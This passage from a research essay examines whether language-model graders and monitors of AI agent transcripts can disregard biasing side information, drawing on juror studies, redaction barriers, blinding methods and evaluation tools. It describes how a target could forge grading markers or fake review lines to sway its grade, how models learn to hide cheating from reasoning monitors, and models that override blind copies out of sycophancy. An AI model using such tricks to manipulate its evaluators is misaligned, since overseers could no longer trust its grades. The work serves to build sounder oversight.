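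The remedy that still worked in a test on 300 new pairs of functions was to check the notes outside the main prompt. A separate call compared each note with the code, and the auditor was then told which notes the code contradicted. This raised deepseek-chat's accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and did not lower it when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

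### A warning that mostly worked

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) report the most encouraging result in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*. They tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an outdated internet standard. The grader saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement, but no sentence saying that one replaced the other. It could also see a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had removed half of the replacements from that record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

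One version included a true warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each grader caught.

| Grader | Texts only | With the incomplete record | With the record and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the warning, three of the four graders did about as well as they had without the record, although Claude's recovery wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Labelling the record as an unverified note from an automated tagger worked almost as well for the same three graders. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore the lost catches for any grader. A grader can therefore take the lack of a recorded problem to mean that there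 is no problem, even when the record makes no false claim.

That finding is relevant to prompts like the one in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security*, which includes a warning about empty logs. Such a warning may help some graders a lot and others very little.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the recovered graders switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts. The graders didn't seem to weigh the record more intelligently, because their old false alarms returned. From the texts alone, GPT-5.5 wrongly said that 8 of 48 current standards had been replaced. When given the record, which was right about those standards, it made none of these mistakes, but with the warning added it made 8 again.

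By the third standard, that is close to success, because the evaluator recovered the blind verdicts. By the fourth, success depends on how complete the record is. With half the replacements missing, the warning reduced GPT-5.5's misses and false alarms over the whole set from 15 to 10. With a complete record, GPT-5.5 made no such errors, so a warning could only have added errors.

### When a grader's own knowledge is enough

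Graders sometimes reject misleading information even when they haven't been warned about it and the prompt tells them to use it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 graders a question, an answer and a reference answer, and told them to mark the answer by the reference. They then replaced the references with wrong ones. A grader that followed its instructions would accept an answer that matched the wrong reference and reject the correct answer.

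When told to follow the reference answers on science questions, GPT-4o followed the original ones 98.5% of the time but randomly chosen wrong ones only 49.8% of the time. A stronger instruction reduced this drop from 48.7 points to 34.1. Lee and colleagues count the drop as a failure because the grader didn't do what they asked, but it offers some protection to an evaluator worried about mistaken labels. It also shows that telling a grader to use information can be as unreliable as telling it to ignore information.

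The protection was weakest against plausible errors, where a grader would need it most. GPT-4o's drop was only 22.0 points when the wrong reference was plausible, so it accepted these errors more readily than absurd ones. Graders also resisted wrong references less on facts that change quickly, which they presumably knew less firmly. A safety grader has no stored knowledge of whether a particular agent deleted its logs to hide something. Its general ideas about safe conduct may protect it in obvious cases but offer little help in this one.

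Some newer models showed much less of this resistance. GPT-5 dropped 2.3 points on the same science questions with random references, so it nearly always followed the wrong reference. GPT-5 might also obey an instruction to disregard a flag, since it did what the prompt asked, or it might give more weight to whatever the prompt contains. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the instruction and the reference favored the same answer.

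Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects here too. GPT-4o's drop on the science questions grew to 66.2 points with random references and shrank to 17.8 with plausible ones, so reasoning made it more likely to reject a random reference and slightly more likely to accept a plausible one.

### When an instruction is worth using

Instructions seem most useful when the grader chooses between a few labels and can determine the right one from the material. This was true of GPT-4.1 on the compliance messages, Sonnet 4.6 on completed agent tasks, and three of the four graders that checked citations. The summarisation score was different because nothing in a text makes it exactly a 4.0 or a 4.5. But the code audits don't fit this simple pattern. The auditor chose between two labels and could see whether the check was there, yet the best instruction still failed on new functions.

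The effect of a warning depends as much on the grader as on the task. The warning that got Gemini and GPT-5.5 to catch problems again did little for Gemma on the same citations. Results can also vary between tasks for the same grader, since GPT-4.1 responded well to a warning about wrong labels but badly to one about earlier scores. In an older study by Sumita and colleagues, a reminder reduced GPT-3.5's deference to a supposed majority more than GPT-4's.

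Wording may explain some of the variation. The more successful instructions gave the grader a reason for doubt, such as a gap in the record or the possibility that an earlier review was unreliable, and left it to examine the evidence. Asking a model to answer as if it didn't know something worked worst. These wordings came from different studies with different graders, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

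None of these studies tested an instruction on transcripts of an AI system's possible misconduct. The deleted log directory is a hard case for such an instruction because the transcript supports both readings. If the flag is a separate line in the prompt, the evaluator should remove it rather than rely on the grader to ignore it. If the flag is part of the conversation and the evaluator can't remove it without changing the evidence, an instruction takes little effort to add and may reduce the flag's influence. Even then, the evaluator shouldn't treat agreement between the grader and the screen as independent confirmation.

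The evaluator can test a particular instruction by grading each run under four prompts that cover every combination of including or omitting the flag and the instruction. This separates the effect the flag still has despite the instruction from any effect the instruction has by itself.

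## Why it is hard to judge as if one did not know

Christian and Mazor argue that a grader told to ignore a flag has to estimate what it would have decided without the flag, and then give that verdict. This estimate is a prediction of the grader's own behaviour in a situation it isn't in, and nothing in the prompt shows whether the prediction is right.

Most language models process a prompt in order and interpret each part in light of what came before, which makes a flag harder to disregard. If the flag precedes the transcript, the model has already processed "concealment (0.83)" when it reads each step the agent took. If the flag comes afterwards, the model still draws on both the flag and the transcript when it writes the verdict.

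### Three ways to miss the blind verdict

Suppose that a grader finds concealment in 30% of its blind runs on the disk-space case, with the instruction in the prompt. Write *b* for that rate, *p* for the grader's own prediction of it, and *v* for the rate at which it finds concealment when the prompt also contains the flag. The residual effect then has two parts:

*v* − *b* = (*p* − *b*) + (*v* − *p*)

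The first part is the error in the grader's prediction of the verdict it would have given. The second is the gap between that predicted verdict and the one it gives. The invented figures below show three ways a grader can fail.

| Failure | Blind rate *b* | Predicted rate *p* | Rate with the flag *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag still acts | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The grader over-corrects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
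| The grader defers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

A grader that the flag still influences mistakes its suspicion for what it would have felt without the flag. One that over-corrects ends up less suspicious than if it had never seen the flag. A grader that defers predicts its blind verdict correctly but sides with the flag anyway. The over-trusting graders in Brown and colleagues' study behaved much like this, although most of those graders had no instruction to ignore the note.

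An evaluator can measure *b* and *v* by running the grader, but can only find *p* by asking the grader, which may report a different value from the one it used. The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy, because better self-prediction would help with the first two failures but not with deference.

### Jurors and judges

Jurors face the same task when a judge tells them to disregard something they have heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts in the direction it favored, and that telling jurors to ignore it did not effectively eliminate its influence. Jurors might comply more when the judge gave a reason.

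The reason for disregarding information can matter a lot. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave students a summary of a murder case with weak evidence. Some students also learned of a recorded phone call in which the defendant incriminated himself.

| What the students learned about the call | Found the defendant guilty |
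|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% |
| The judge admitted it | 79% |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| The judge excluded it because the recording was inaudible | 24% |

Telling students to disregard the call because there was no warrant removed less than half of its effect, while telling them to disregard it because the recording was inaudible removed all of it. An inaudible recording is hardly evidence, so the students given that reason had little to disregard. Those told about the missing warrant had to set aside a call they had every reason to believe.

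Instructions can also backfire. In an early experiment with 30 mock juries, the average award to an injured passenger was $33,000 when jurors learned the defendant had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned he had some. It rose to $46,000 when the judge told them to disregard the insurance. With so few juries, the exact amounts mean little. Some later studies also found a backfire, while others found no effect, full compliance or over-correction. In one study that found over-correction, mock jurors who enjoyed effortful thinking over-corrected more than the others.

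Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested whether judges, who understand the rules and apply them for a living, can disregard inadmissible information. They recruited 265 judges at five conferences and gave each one some of seven scenarios. For each scenario, one group saw the inadmissible information and another did not. In one scenario, a teacher had lost an arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. Before the trial, his lawyer had either demanded a particular sum to settle or named no figure. The materials included a reminder that settlement talks are inadmissible.

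| Settlement demand | Judges | Mean award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| None | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

Each demand belongs with the control group above it. The medians moved less than the means, but in the same direction. This scenario is also the closest to showing a grader an earlier score, because a number from a previous stage shifted a later number towards it.

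Judges were also influenced by information they had themselves ruled out. In a contract dispute, the plaintiff had admitted to his lawyer, in a taped conversation, that he had never asked for what he was now claiming. Among judges who knew nothing of the tape, 25 of 45 (56%) found for him. Among those who read an extract and then ruled it privileged, only 7 of 24 did. Another 12 judges read the extract and ordered the tape's release, and 3 of them found for him. In total, 10 of the 36 judges who read the extract (28%) found for the plaintiff, so the drop doesn't come from which judges chose to exclude the tape.

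### When people comply

In two of the seven scenarios, the judges managed to ignore what they knew. One involved a confession that the police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. According to *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post about the research, 20.7% of the judges who knew of the suppressed statement convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who didn't. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but there could still be a small effect. In the other scenario, judges had to decide whether the police had good grounds for a search, and some of them knew what the search had found. Wistrich and colleagues note that both scenarios directly involved constitutional rights.

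Studies of mock jurors suggest that people are more likely to succeed in disregarding information when they don't need it to decide well, when it isn't vivid or emotional, and when they aren't under a heavy mental load. The studies also suggest that the most important factor is whether something has discredited the information or at least cast doubt on it. In a separate experiment, students rated a teaching assistant's niceness out of ten. The average was 9.33 from students who had heard nothing bad about her and 6.58 from those who had. It was 6.71 when the person who had passed on the criticism said she shouldn't have mentioned it, and 8.09 when she said she had confused the assistant with someone else, so even a full retraction removed only about 55% of the damage.

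Psychologists explain the remainder partly by what people do with information after they receive it. In one study, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fakes, and the experimenters told some of them that they had done well. The experimenters later revealed that all the notes were fake and the scores meaningless, but those students still expected to do well at a real version of the task. One had attributed her success to her love of Sylvia Plath's poetry, and she kept that explanation after learning that her score was meaningless. A grader that reasons in writing could do something similar. Once it has written that the agent chose the log directory suspiciously early, that sentence stays in its context even if it later discounts the flag.

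The human results fit the pattern among graders, where the more successful warnings gave a reason for doubt. They also suggest that such warnings can't always be used, because an evaluator can truthfully tell a grader that a record is incomplete, but not that a flag is worthless when the screen is right nine times in ten. The more accurate the screen, the more the grader resembles the students who heard about the missing warrant.

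The comparison between jurors and language models is limited. Some explanations for why people fail to disregard information, such as resentment at being told what to think, may not apply to a model. Jurors also gain nothing by reproducing exactly the verdict they would have reached without the information, whereas a model could in principle learn to do this from millions of examples.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

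Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past event as more predictable than it was. People who know the outcome give more weight to the signs that pointed to it and can't easily recover how things looked beforehand. A grader would face the same difficulty if its prompt mentioned that investigators later needed the deleted logs.

Researchers who test language models as forecasters run into this when they ask about events that the training data already cover. A common solution is to tell the model to use only what it could have known before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested it on nine models with about 470 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some had resolved before the models' training data ended and the rest afterwards. The models gave probabilities under an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 2023,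 and the researchers scored each answer with the Brier score:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Each forecast is scored by its squared difference from the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If the models could set aside what they knew, they should have scored about the same on events they had seen and events they had not. Without the instruction to do so, they scored much better on the events they had seen. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall, but 91% on business questions and only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contain far more about elections and wars than about company figures.

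Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a much smaller difference than the models', so harder questions probably don't explain the models' whole gap. A comparison on identical questions also suggests that models score better on events covered by their training data. On events from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to the end of that year, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events that neither had seen, their scores were close.

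The paper doesn't sort its questions perfectly. One of its examples treats a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon in late 2024 as unknown to a Gemini model, though the paper dates that model's training data to January 2025. Such mistakes would make the gap look smaller, so they don't undermine the finding.

When the models reasoned in writing under the instruction to disregard later events, more than 98% of their reasoning didn't mention those events, yet their forecasts still benefited from knowing them. The absence of such mentions is therefore not reliable evidence that a model followed the instruction, and the same is true of graders' explanations.

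This study is most relevant to side information that the grader already has from training, such as a named model's reputation. A flag may be easier to ignore because it is on a single line that the instruction can specify, unlike knowledge from training.

### Characters who know too much

A role-playing model's task is closer to the grader's, because the forbidden information is in its prompt. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is hidden in the warehouse, and a companion then asks what they said. The model understands the Spanish, but the prompt makes clear that the character can't.

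Zhang wrote 480 scenes, each with a twin that differed only in the hidden object and place. A character might mention a warehouse by chance, so the score is the share of replies that name the scene's own fact minus the share that name the twin's. The score is 0 points for pure guessing and 100 if the character always gives the secret away.

Across 11 open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), the average leak was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. The models usually understood the rules. When asked separately whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of scenes, and the leak was still 68 points on the scenes that models got right. These models could state what the character knew but still spoke as if the character knew more, which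 looks more like deference than a mistaken prediction.

Five of the six proprietary models kept the leak at or below 9 points in all the core conditions. They also used what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so they weren't avoiding leaks by saying nothing. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had a leak of 26 points for a foreign language in the basic version, which fell to 3 when Zhang allowed it more reasoning.

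Good behaviour sometimes depended on details that should not have mattered. Gemma-4-31B's score for unheard speech rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the scene's data changed. When Zhang changed four features of the prompt together, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, but the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A grader that ignores a flag in one template may therefore fail to ignore it in another.

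Asking a model to filter its own input caused a different problem. In one comparison, when six open-weight models first rewrote the scene to contain only what the character could perceive, their use of private messages the character was allowed to read fell by 41 points. A grader asked to set aside an earlier screen's result might likewise discard part of the transcript that resembles such a result.

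### Inside a biased grader

Both studies infer what a model does with forbidden information from its answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, looked for the influence directly. They had seven graders score answers to 4,500 questions on a scale of 1 to 10, with and without cues that were not reliable evidence of quality. Adding a claim that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave by 1.56 points. Adding a claim that 92% had found it helpful also lowered the average, by almost half a point.

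As a model reads, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Xu and colleagues recorded these at the end of the prompt in three open-weight graders. Each kind of cue shifted the activations in its own consistent direction, and these directions became more distinct in later layers. The shifts were mostly separate from the main ways the activations differed between questions.

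To test whether a direction affected the score or merely accompanied it, they changed the activations in one layer while the model was running:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of numbers, *v* is the direction for one kind of cue, and *α* sets the size and sign of the change. Adding the direction to a prompt with no cue made the scores resemble biased ones, and subtracting it from a prompt with the cue brought them nearly back to normal. A random direction of the same length had less than about a tenth of the effect.

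Acting on the direction therefore reduced the bias, but under favourable conditions. The researchers used cases where the cue had already moved the score by at least two points, and they knew which cue to counteract. The direction for a different cue worked less than half as well. They describe the intervention as a test of cause and effect, not a proposed remedy. The intervention also requires access to the model's internals, which most evaluators who use a proprietary grader don't have.

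Measuring activations along these directions may be more useful than changing them. A simple formula based on how far the activations had moved along the directions predicted which answers would lose at least a point, with an AUC of 0.82 on three held-out question sets. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. A language model given only the text reached about 0.63. In principle, an evaluator could use such a detector to decide which verdicts to repeat blind.

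The main experiments don't include a prompt that tells the grader to ignore the cue, so they can't show whether such an instruction returns the activations to where they would have been without the cue, moves them somewhere else, or leaves them unchanged and affects only the final step. Knowing which of these happens would help distinguish a grader that is still influenced by the cue from one that over-corrects.

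### Whether better models will solve this

Zhang's results are the best reason for optimism. Five commercial models from four companies mostly avoided revealing a secret in their prompts, and more reasoning nearly eliminated the problem in a sixth. This suggests that the difficulty is not inherent in how language models read.

The reason for the difference is less clear. Larger models in the same family often leaked more. In the Qwen3.5 family, the leak for foreign speech rose from 14 points in the smallest model tested to 83 in one about 11 times its size, possibly because the smallest often failed to understand the foreign sentence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger open-weight model, leaked 71 points for foreign speech and 78 for unheard speech. Some part of the proprietary models' training may explain their success, but Zhang didn't test this.

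Role-play is also easier than grading because a character keeps a secret by not mentioning an object and a place, which anyone can check. A grader can avoid mentioning the flag and still let it affect a close verdict. Zhang included a test closer to grading, in which characters chose where to search. Changing the hidden fact moved the choices of four open-weight models by 49 to 63 points. The proprietary models didn't take this test, so their good results don't cover the behaviour most like a verdict.

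In Brown and colleagues' results, the false expert note did the most damage to the most accurate grader and the least to the next most accurate, which counts against the idea that more capable graders are harder to sway. But the four graders' blind accuracy ranged only from about 71% to 76%, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of capability. The main experiment also did not tell graders to ignore the note, so it did not test whether more accurate graders are better at disregarding something when told to.

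The forecasting study raises a similar concern about reasoning. With the instruction in place, the gap between known and unknown events was 0.086 for the three models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the other six. Li and colleagues suggest that this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that looks compliant. The reasoning models may also have had more to suppress because they remembered more about the events.

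Xu and colleagues found that the bias was smaller in some models. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.85 to 0.94 points in the three graders with 14 billion parameters or fewer, by 0.61 in Llama-3.3-70B and by 0.36 in GPT-4.1. The researchers say that the effect doesn't track model size, which is true among the small graders, but all three were more biased than any of the other four. None of these models is recent, and the figures measure the effect of seeing the cues, not of being told to disregard them.

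A more capable grader could plausibly get better at predicting the verdict it would have reached without the information, which would reduce both lingering influence and over-correction. Deference depends more on how its developers trained it. A model trained to take expert feedback seriously may still defer to it however well it understands the case. To find out whether capability reduces these effects, researchers would have to measure how much the information still affects verdicts after graders are told to disregard it, using the same flagged transcripts for several generations of one model family.

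## How barriers are built and how information gets through them

Keeping information from graders is more reliable than telling them to disregard it, because they often fail to set aside what they have read. A barrier is easiest to trust when software assembles the grader's input from a short list of approved items, and hardest to trust when another model rewrites the transcript.

### Five kinds of barrier

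The strongest barrier is to have software build the grader's input only from listed fields. In the disk-space case, the list would contain the operator's request, the agent's commands with their output, the agent's final report, and the rule for concealment. This keeps out the screen's flag and any field that somebody later adds to the run's record. But the list controls only whole fields, so if the operator mentioned the flag in a message to the agent, the grader sees it with the rest of the conversation.

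A fresh call starts the grader with no earlier conversation. In a revision loop, this removes the 2 out of 5 given to the agent's first report and any reasoning the grader wrote for that score. If the prompt template includes the screen's result, however, the new call will include it too. A fresh call is still needed because deleting a fact and continuing the same conversation doesn't work. When Christian and Mazor showed models a full scenario and then a redacted one, the models' answers stayed far from those they gave without seeing the redacted information.

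If the grader has a shell, the evaluator has to limit which files it can open as well as keep the prompt clean. A grader in the disk-space case should be able to check which directories remain and how large they are, but not open the folder where the screen writes its results. The simplest solution is to give the grader a copy of the server made after the agent finished and before the screen ran, so the copy can't contain the screen's results. A list of forbidden folders is weaker because the result may also be in a log or cache that the evaluator forgot to list. Even an early copy contains whatever the run itself left behind, such as a configuration file that names the model. If the grader also has network access, it may be able to query the results server.

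Redaction by rule deletes or replaces text that matches a pattern. A rule might remove every line that begins "Earlier screen:" and replace each model's name with "the agent". Rules take little compute and work the same way every time, and anyone can read them. They miss whatever their author didn't foresee. For example, "The monitor didn't like your clean-up" contains no score, label or model name, so these rules would leave it in.

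Many grading templates mark where the graded material begins and ends, so a target could try to manipulate its grade by writing a fake end marker in its answer. To prevent this, Inspect rewrites such markers when they appear in an answer. UK AISI calls this only a partial defence, because the rule misses look-alikes with unusual brackets or spaces, and a grader may still treat a rewritten marker as real.

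A rule can also remove too little of what it finds. In one of Kapetanovic and colleagues' tests, deleting an earlier score but keeping the notice that the answer was a revision would have left part of the effect. Other rules remove too much. For example, a rule that deleted every line containing the word "flag" could delete the agent's explanation of how it chose the files, because the word can refer to an option that changes what a shell command does.

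A model can redact paraphrases that a rule would miss. If told to remove every sign of an earlier screen, it would probably catch the remark about the monitor. But it might also delete evidence or reword the agent's report, so that the grader would be judging words the agent never wrote. Its mistakes can differ from one transcript to the next, so checking 20 redactions gives an evaluator only a rough idea of how good the other thousand are.

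### A blinded copy of the same model

Christian and Mazor tested whether a model that has seen the biasing facts can redact them itself. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5 7B a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's answer. For example, GPT-4.1 had to decide whether to publish a photographer's picture as if it didn't know the photographer's race or gender. It sent the copy the relevant details without either fact, then read the copy's answer before giving its own.

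The models often didn't use the tool. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in 24% of cases and Qwen in 30%. When told to answer as if they didn't know race and gender, they consulted a copy in 35% and 8% of cases, respectively. When told only not to discriminate, they almost never consulted one.

The prompts they wrote for their copies were also imperfect. The table shows how often these prompts still contained the information they were supposed to hide.

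| Model and instruction | Race stated | Gender stated | Gendered pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, ignore | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1, as if it didn't know | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ignore | 8% | 16% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, as if it didn't know | 7% | 10% | 65% |

GPT-4.1 never stated the person's gender directly, but up to a third of its prompts revealed it through a pronoun. Some prompts also left out the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation.

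Christian and Mazor tested what models do with a properly blinded answer by writing the redactions themselves and putting the copy's reply into the conversation. In the decisions about matters such as loans and promotions, both models mostly followed the copy. Their answers came closer to the blind ones than under any other remedy in the study, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

The method worked less well on disputes between a user and somebody else, where the copy was given "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of "my side" and "their side". Qwen followed the copy's answer in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. GPT-4.1 followed it more often when the copy sided with the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen showed the same tendency, but the paper's figures of 94% and 89% can't both be right, because the overall rate of 85% should lie between them. Both models still favoured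 the user, though much less than when they had only an instruction.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic". The models had the copy's blind answer in front of them when they overrode it, but the data don't show intent, because whatever drew the models towards the user could also have affected how much weight they gave that answer. The log contains the prompt to the copy, the copy's answer and the final answer, so anyone can see when the model overrode its copy.

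A safety grader that had seen the flag could bias its copy without mentioning the flag. It might write, "An agent deleted its own command logs and didn't say so in its report. Was this concealment?" That summary omits the full disk and the nightly job. An evaluator can avoid this by having software send the copy the original transcript, and can keep the first grader from overriding the copy's verdict by recording that verdict unchanged.

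### What current tools give their graders

Inspect's default grading prompt is close to the strongest kind of barrier because it contains a short, fixed list of items, but an evaluator can weaken it with a template that prints metadata. Writing a custom scoring function gives the evaluator even more freedom. According to UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, the function receives the state of the finished task and the reference answer, and the evaluator decides what to do with them. An evaluator who needs the full conversation can supply a function that controls how the grader sees it, and redaction rules can naturally go in that function.

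If the evaluator doesn't name a grader, Inspect by default uses the model under evaluation to grade its own answers. The prompt doesn't contain this information, but the grader has the same style and blind spots as the target. An evaluator can change a setting so that Inspect stops with an error instead.

Inspect also prevents a target from forging side information. Its default templates put each part of the prompt between markers that carry a random code, which Inspect generates after the target has answered. Without the code, a target could write a fake end marker followed by "Earlier review: no concealment", which might look like the evaluator's text. The code lets the grader identify the line as part of the answer, but the line can still influence the grader. In the study by Brown and colleagues, a note inside the transcript kept about half its effect.

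According to Safety Research's *Scorer*, an older version of the documentation, Petri's judge reads the conversation from the target's perspective. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* describes two views in Petri's logs. The target's view shows exactly what the target saw, and the auditor's view adds the auditor's reasoning and tool calls. A judge that read the auditor's view could learn which misconduct the auditor was trying to provoke.

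Petri's judge also has an optional setting for extra instructions that give it context. An evaluator could use this setting to explain an unusual tool, but could also undo the barrier by writing "we suspect that this model hides its actions".

The way Petri explores scenarios may also give the judge extra information. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and try a different approach. The target remembers nothing of the abandoned attempt, but the judge reads all the attempts on one timeline, with the branching points marked. If the agent lies about the deleted logs in one branch and answers honestly in another, the judge reads the honest answer with the lie in its context. This suits scoring the audit as a whole, but an evaluator who wants an independent verdict on each branch has to separate the branches first.

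Developers also withhold information from graders for reasons unrelated to fair verdicts. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that automated graders do not see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, during reinforcement learning. This probably helps keep that reasoning informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for thoughts about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing such thoughts down. A safety evaluation doesn't train the target on each verdict, so this concern applies much less directly. In the disk-space case, hiding the agent's reasoning from the grader might remove the best evidence there is.

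### Names, file names and queues

The most obvious leak occurs when the target names itself. An agent may introduce itself to the operator, sign a code change with its product name, or run a command whose output includes the name of its underlying model. Its system prompt may also begin with its name and its developer's. Removing the model's name from the evaluation record doesn't remove these mentions.

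The flag can also leak through file names, folder names and logs. A grader that opens the transcript from a folder called "flagged" or a file called "run_0412_concealment" learns the screen's result before reading the transcript. A tool's log may record that a monitoring program paused the run for review. These leaks are easy to fix once noticed, for instance by copying every transcript to a folder with a neutral name.

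The choice of cases can leak information more subtly. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), code checked every run for patterns of misconduct, and a person then read each flagged run and made the final decision. If people receive only flagged runs, hiding the flag doesn't keep them from knowing about it. For the examples the paper quotes, a second person graded the runs without seeing the first person's decision, but could presumably still assume that the code had flagged them.

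A language model grading a run in a fresh call has an advantage over people working through a queue, because nothing in its context has to indicate how the run was chosen. It loses that advantage if the prompt begins "Review this flagged run" or if one call contains 20 runs that all look suspicious. People need a mixture of flagged and unflagged runs in their queue so that they can't assume each run was flagged.

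Some questions make blinding impossible. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studied AI-written clinical notes and had a clinician answer 70 items in one sitting. For eight of them, the clinician decided whether a flag on a note marked a real defect and whether a repair had fixed it. The paper calls this part "not blindable" because each item prints the flag and the repair, and it treats the answers as an endorsement rather than a measurement. In another part, the clinician decided whether a fact was in a note without knowing which automated judge had said what. Similarly, in the disk-space case, a grader can judge blind whether the agent concealed what it had done, but not whether the screen was right.

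### When the work identifies its author

A transcript with no names in it may still reveal which model produced it, because models differ in how they phrase reports, how they lay out code, and what they choose to do. Chae and colleagues showed that choices alone can be enough. Their ten models only picked story elements from a fixed list, and a simple classifier guessed which model had made each selection by looking at the five most similar selections. It was right for 50.7% of the 300 selections, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was similar when the classifier used anywhere from one to seven similar selections.

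An agent's transcript contains many more choices than that, such as which command to run first or whether to check free space before deleting anything. Removing names and even rewriting every sentence might therefore not hide which model produced it. But the study's selections involved neither prose nor conduct as an agent, so it doesn't measure how recognisable a model is from either.

The classifier's result also doesn't show that the graders recognised the source of a selection. The classifier had labelled examples from every model to compare, while each grader saw one selection at a time and wasn't asked to name its source. When selections were unlabelled, the graders also showed no overall preference for their own in the adjusted scores. Chae and colleagues suggest that the pattern was too weak for a grader to detect. Some graders may also have detected it without changing their scores.

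Opposite biases in different graders could cancel out in the average. Another analysis restored the two graders that the main one had left out and let the degree of self-preference vary by grader. The average was still not significant, but the estimated spread between graders was 0.41 to 0.63 points on the seven-point scale, about as large as the effect of the "own" and "other" labels. So there is no sign that unlabelled authorship affected scores in general, but the study can't rule out an effect on a particular grader.

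### Testing whether the grader can tell

An evaluator can test for this kind of leak by asking the grader to guess which model produced each transcript. Suppose the evaluation compares four models, and the evaluator takes 50 transcripts from each. The grader receives each transcript exactly as it would for grading, but the evaluator asks for the guess in a separate call so that the question doesn't influence the verdict.

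If nothing leaks, the grader should be right on about 50 of the 200 transcripts. Suppose it is right on 80:

standard error = √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 6.1

(80 − 50) / 6.1 ≈ 4.9

A result 4.9 standard errors above chance is very unlikely to be luck, so something in the transcripts identifies the models. To get a sense of the size of the leak, imagine that the grader recognises some share *k* of the transcripts for certain and guesses the rest:

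*k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25 = 0.40

This gives *k* = 0.20, meaning the grader recognised 40 transcripts and guessed another 40 correctly among the remaining 160. The evaluator can then look at which transcripts the grader got right. If most of them contain a model's name, a redaction rule may fix the problem. Otherwise, the leak is probably in the model's style or conduct.

Each model needs to supply the same number of transcripts. If 80 of the 200 came from one model, a grader that always guessed that model would be right 80 times without recognising anything. The calculation also assumes that the transcripts are independent, which they may not be if many come from the same scenario. A result near 50 is reassuring but not conclusive, because a grader could recognise a few per cent of the transcripts and still make fewer than about 62 correct guesses, which is two standard errors above chance.

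### When a leak affects the verdict

A grader that can identify the target model may still judge it fairly. Recognition biases the verdict only if the grader judges the same conduct differently depending on the model. If the transcript names the model, the evaluator can test for this by making two copies that differ only in the name and having the grader assess each several times in fresh calls. If the grader finds concealment equally often in both, the name isn't affecting its verdicts, at least for that pair of models.

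Style leaks are harder to test because there is no name to swap. The evaluator can instead add one, naming the true model in one copy of the prompt and a different model in another. If the false name doesn't change the verdict, the grader's own guess about the author probably doesn't either. If it does, the evaluator can roughly estimate the leak's effect by multiplying the size of the change by the share of transcripts the grader recognises in the recognition test. For example, if changing the name moves the rate of concealment findings by 10 percentage points and the grader recognises 20% of transcripts, the leak might move the overall rate by about 2 points. This assumes that the grader reacts to a name it has guessed as it does to one in the prompt, which nobody has established.

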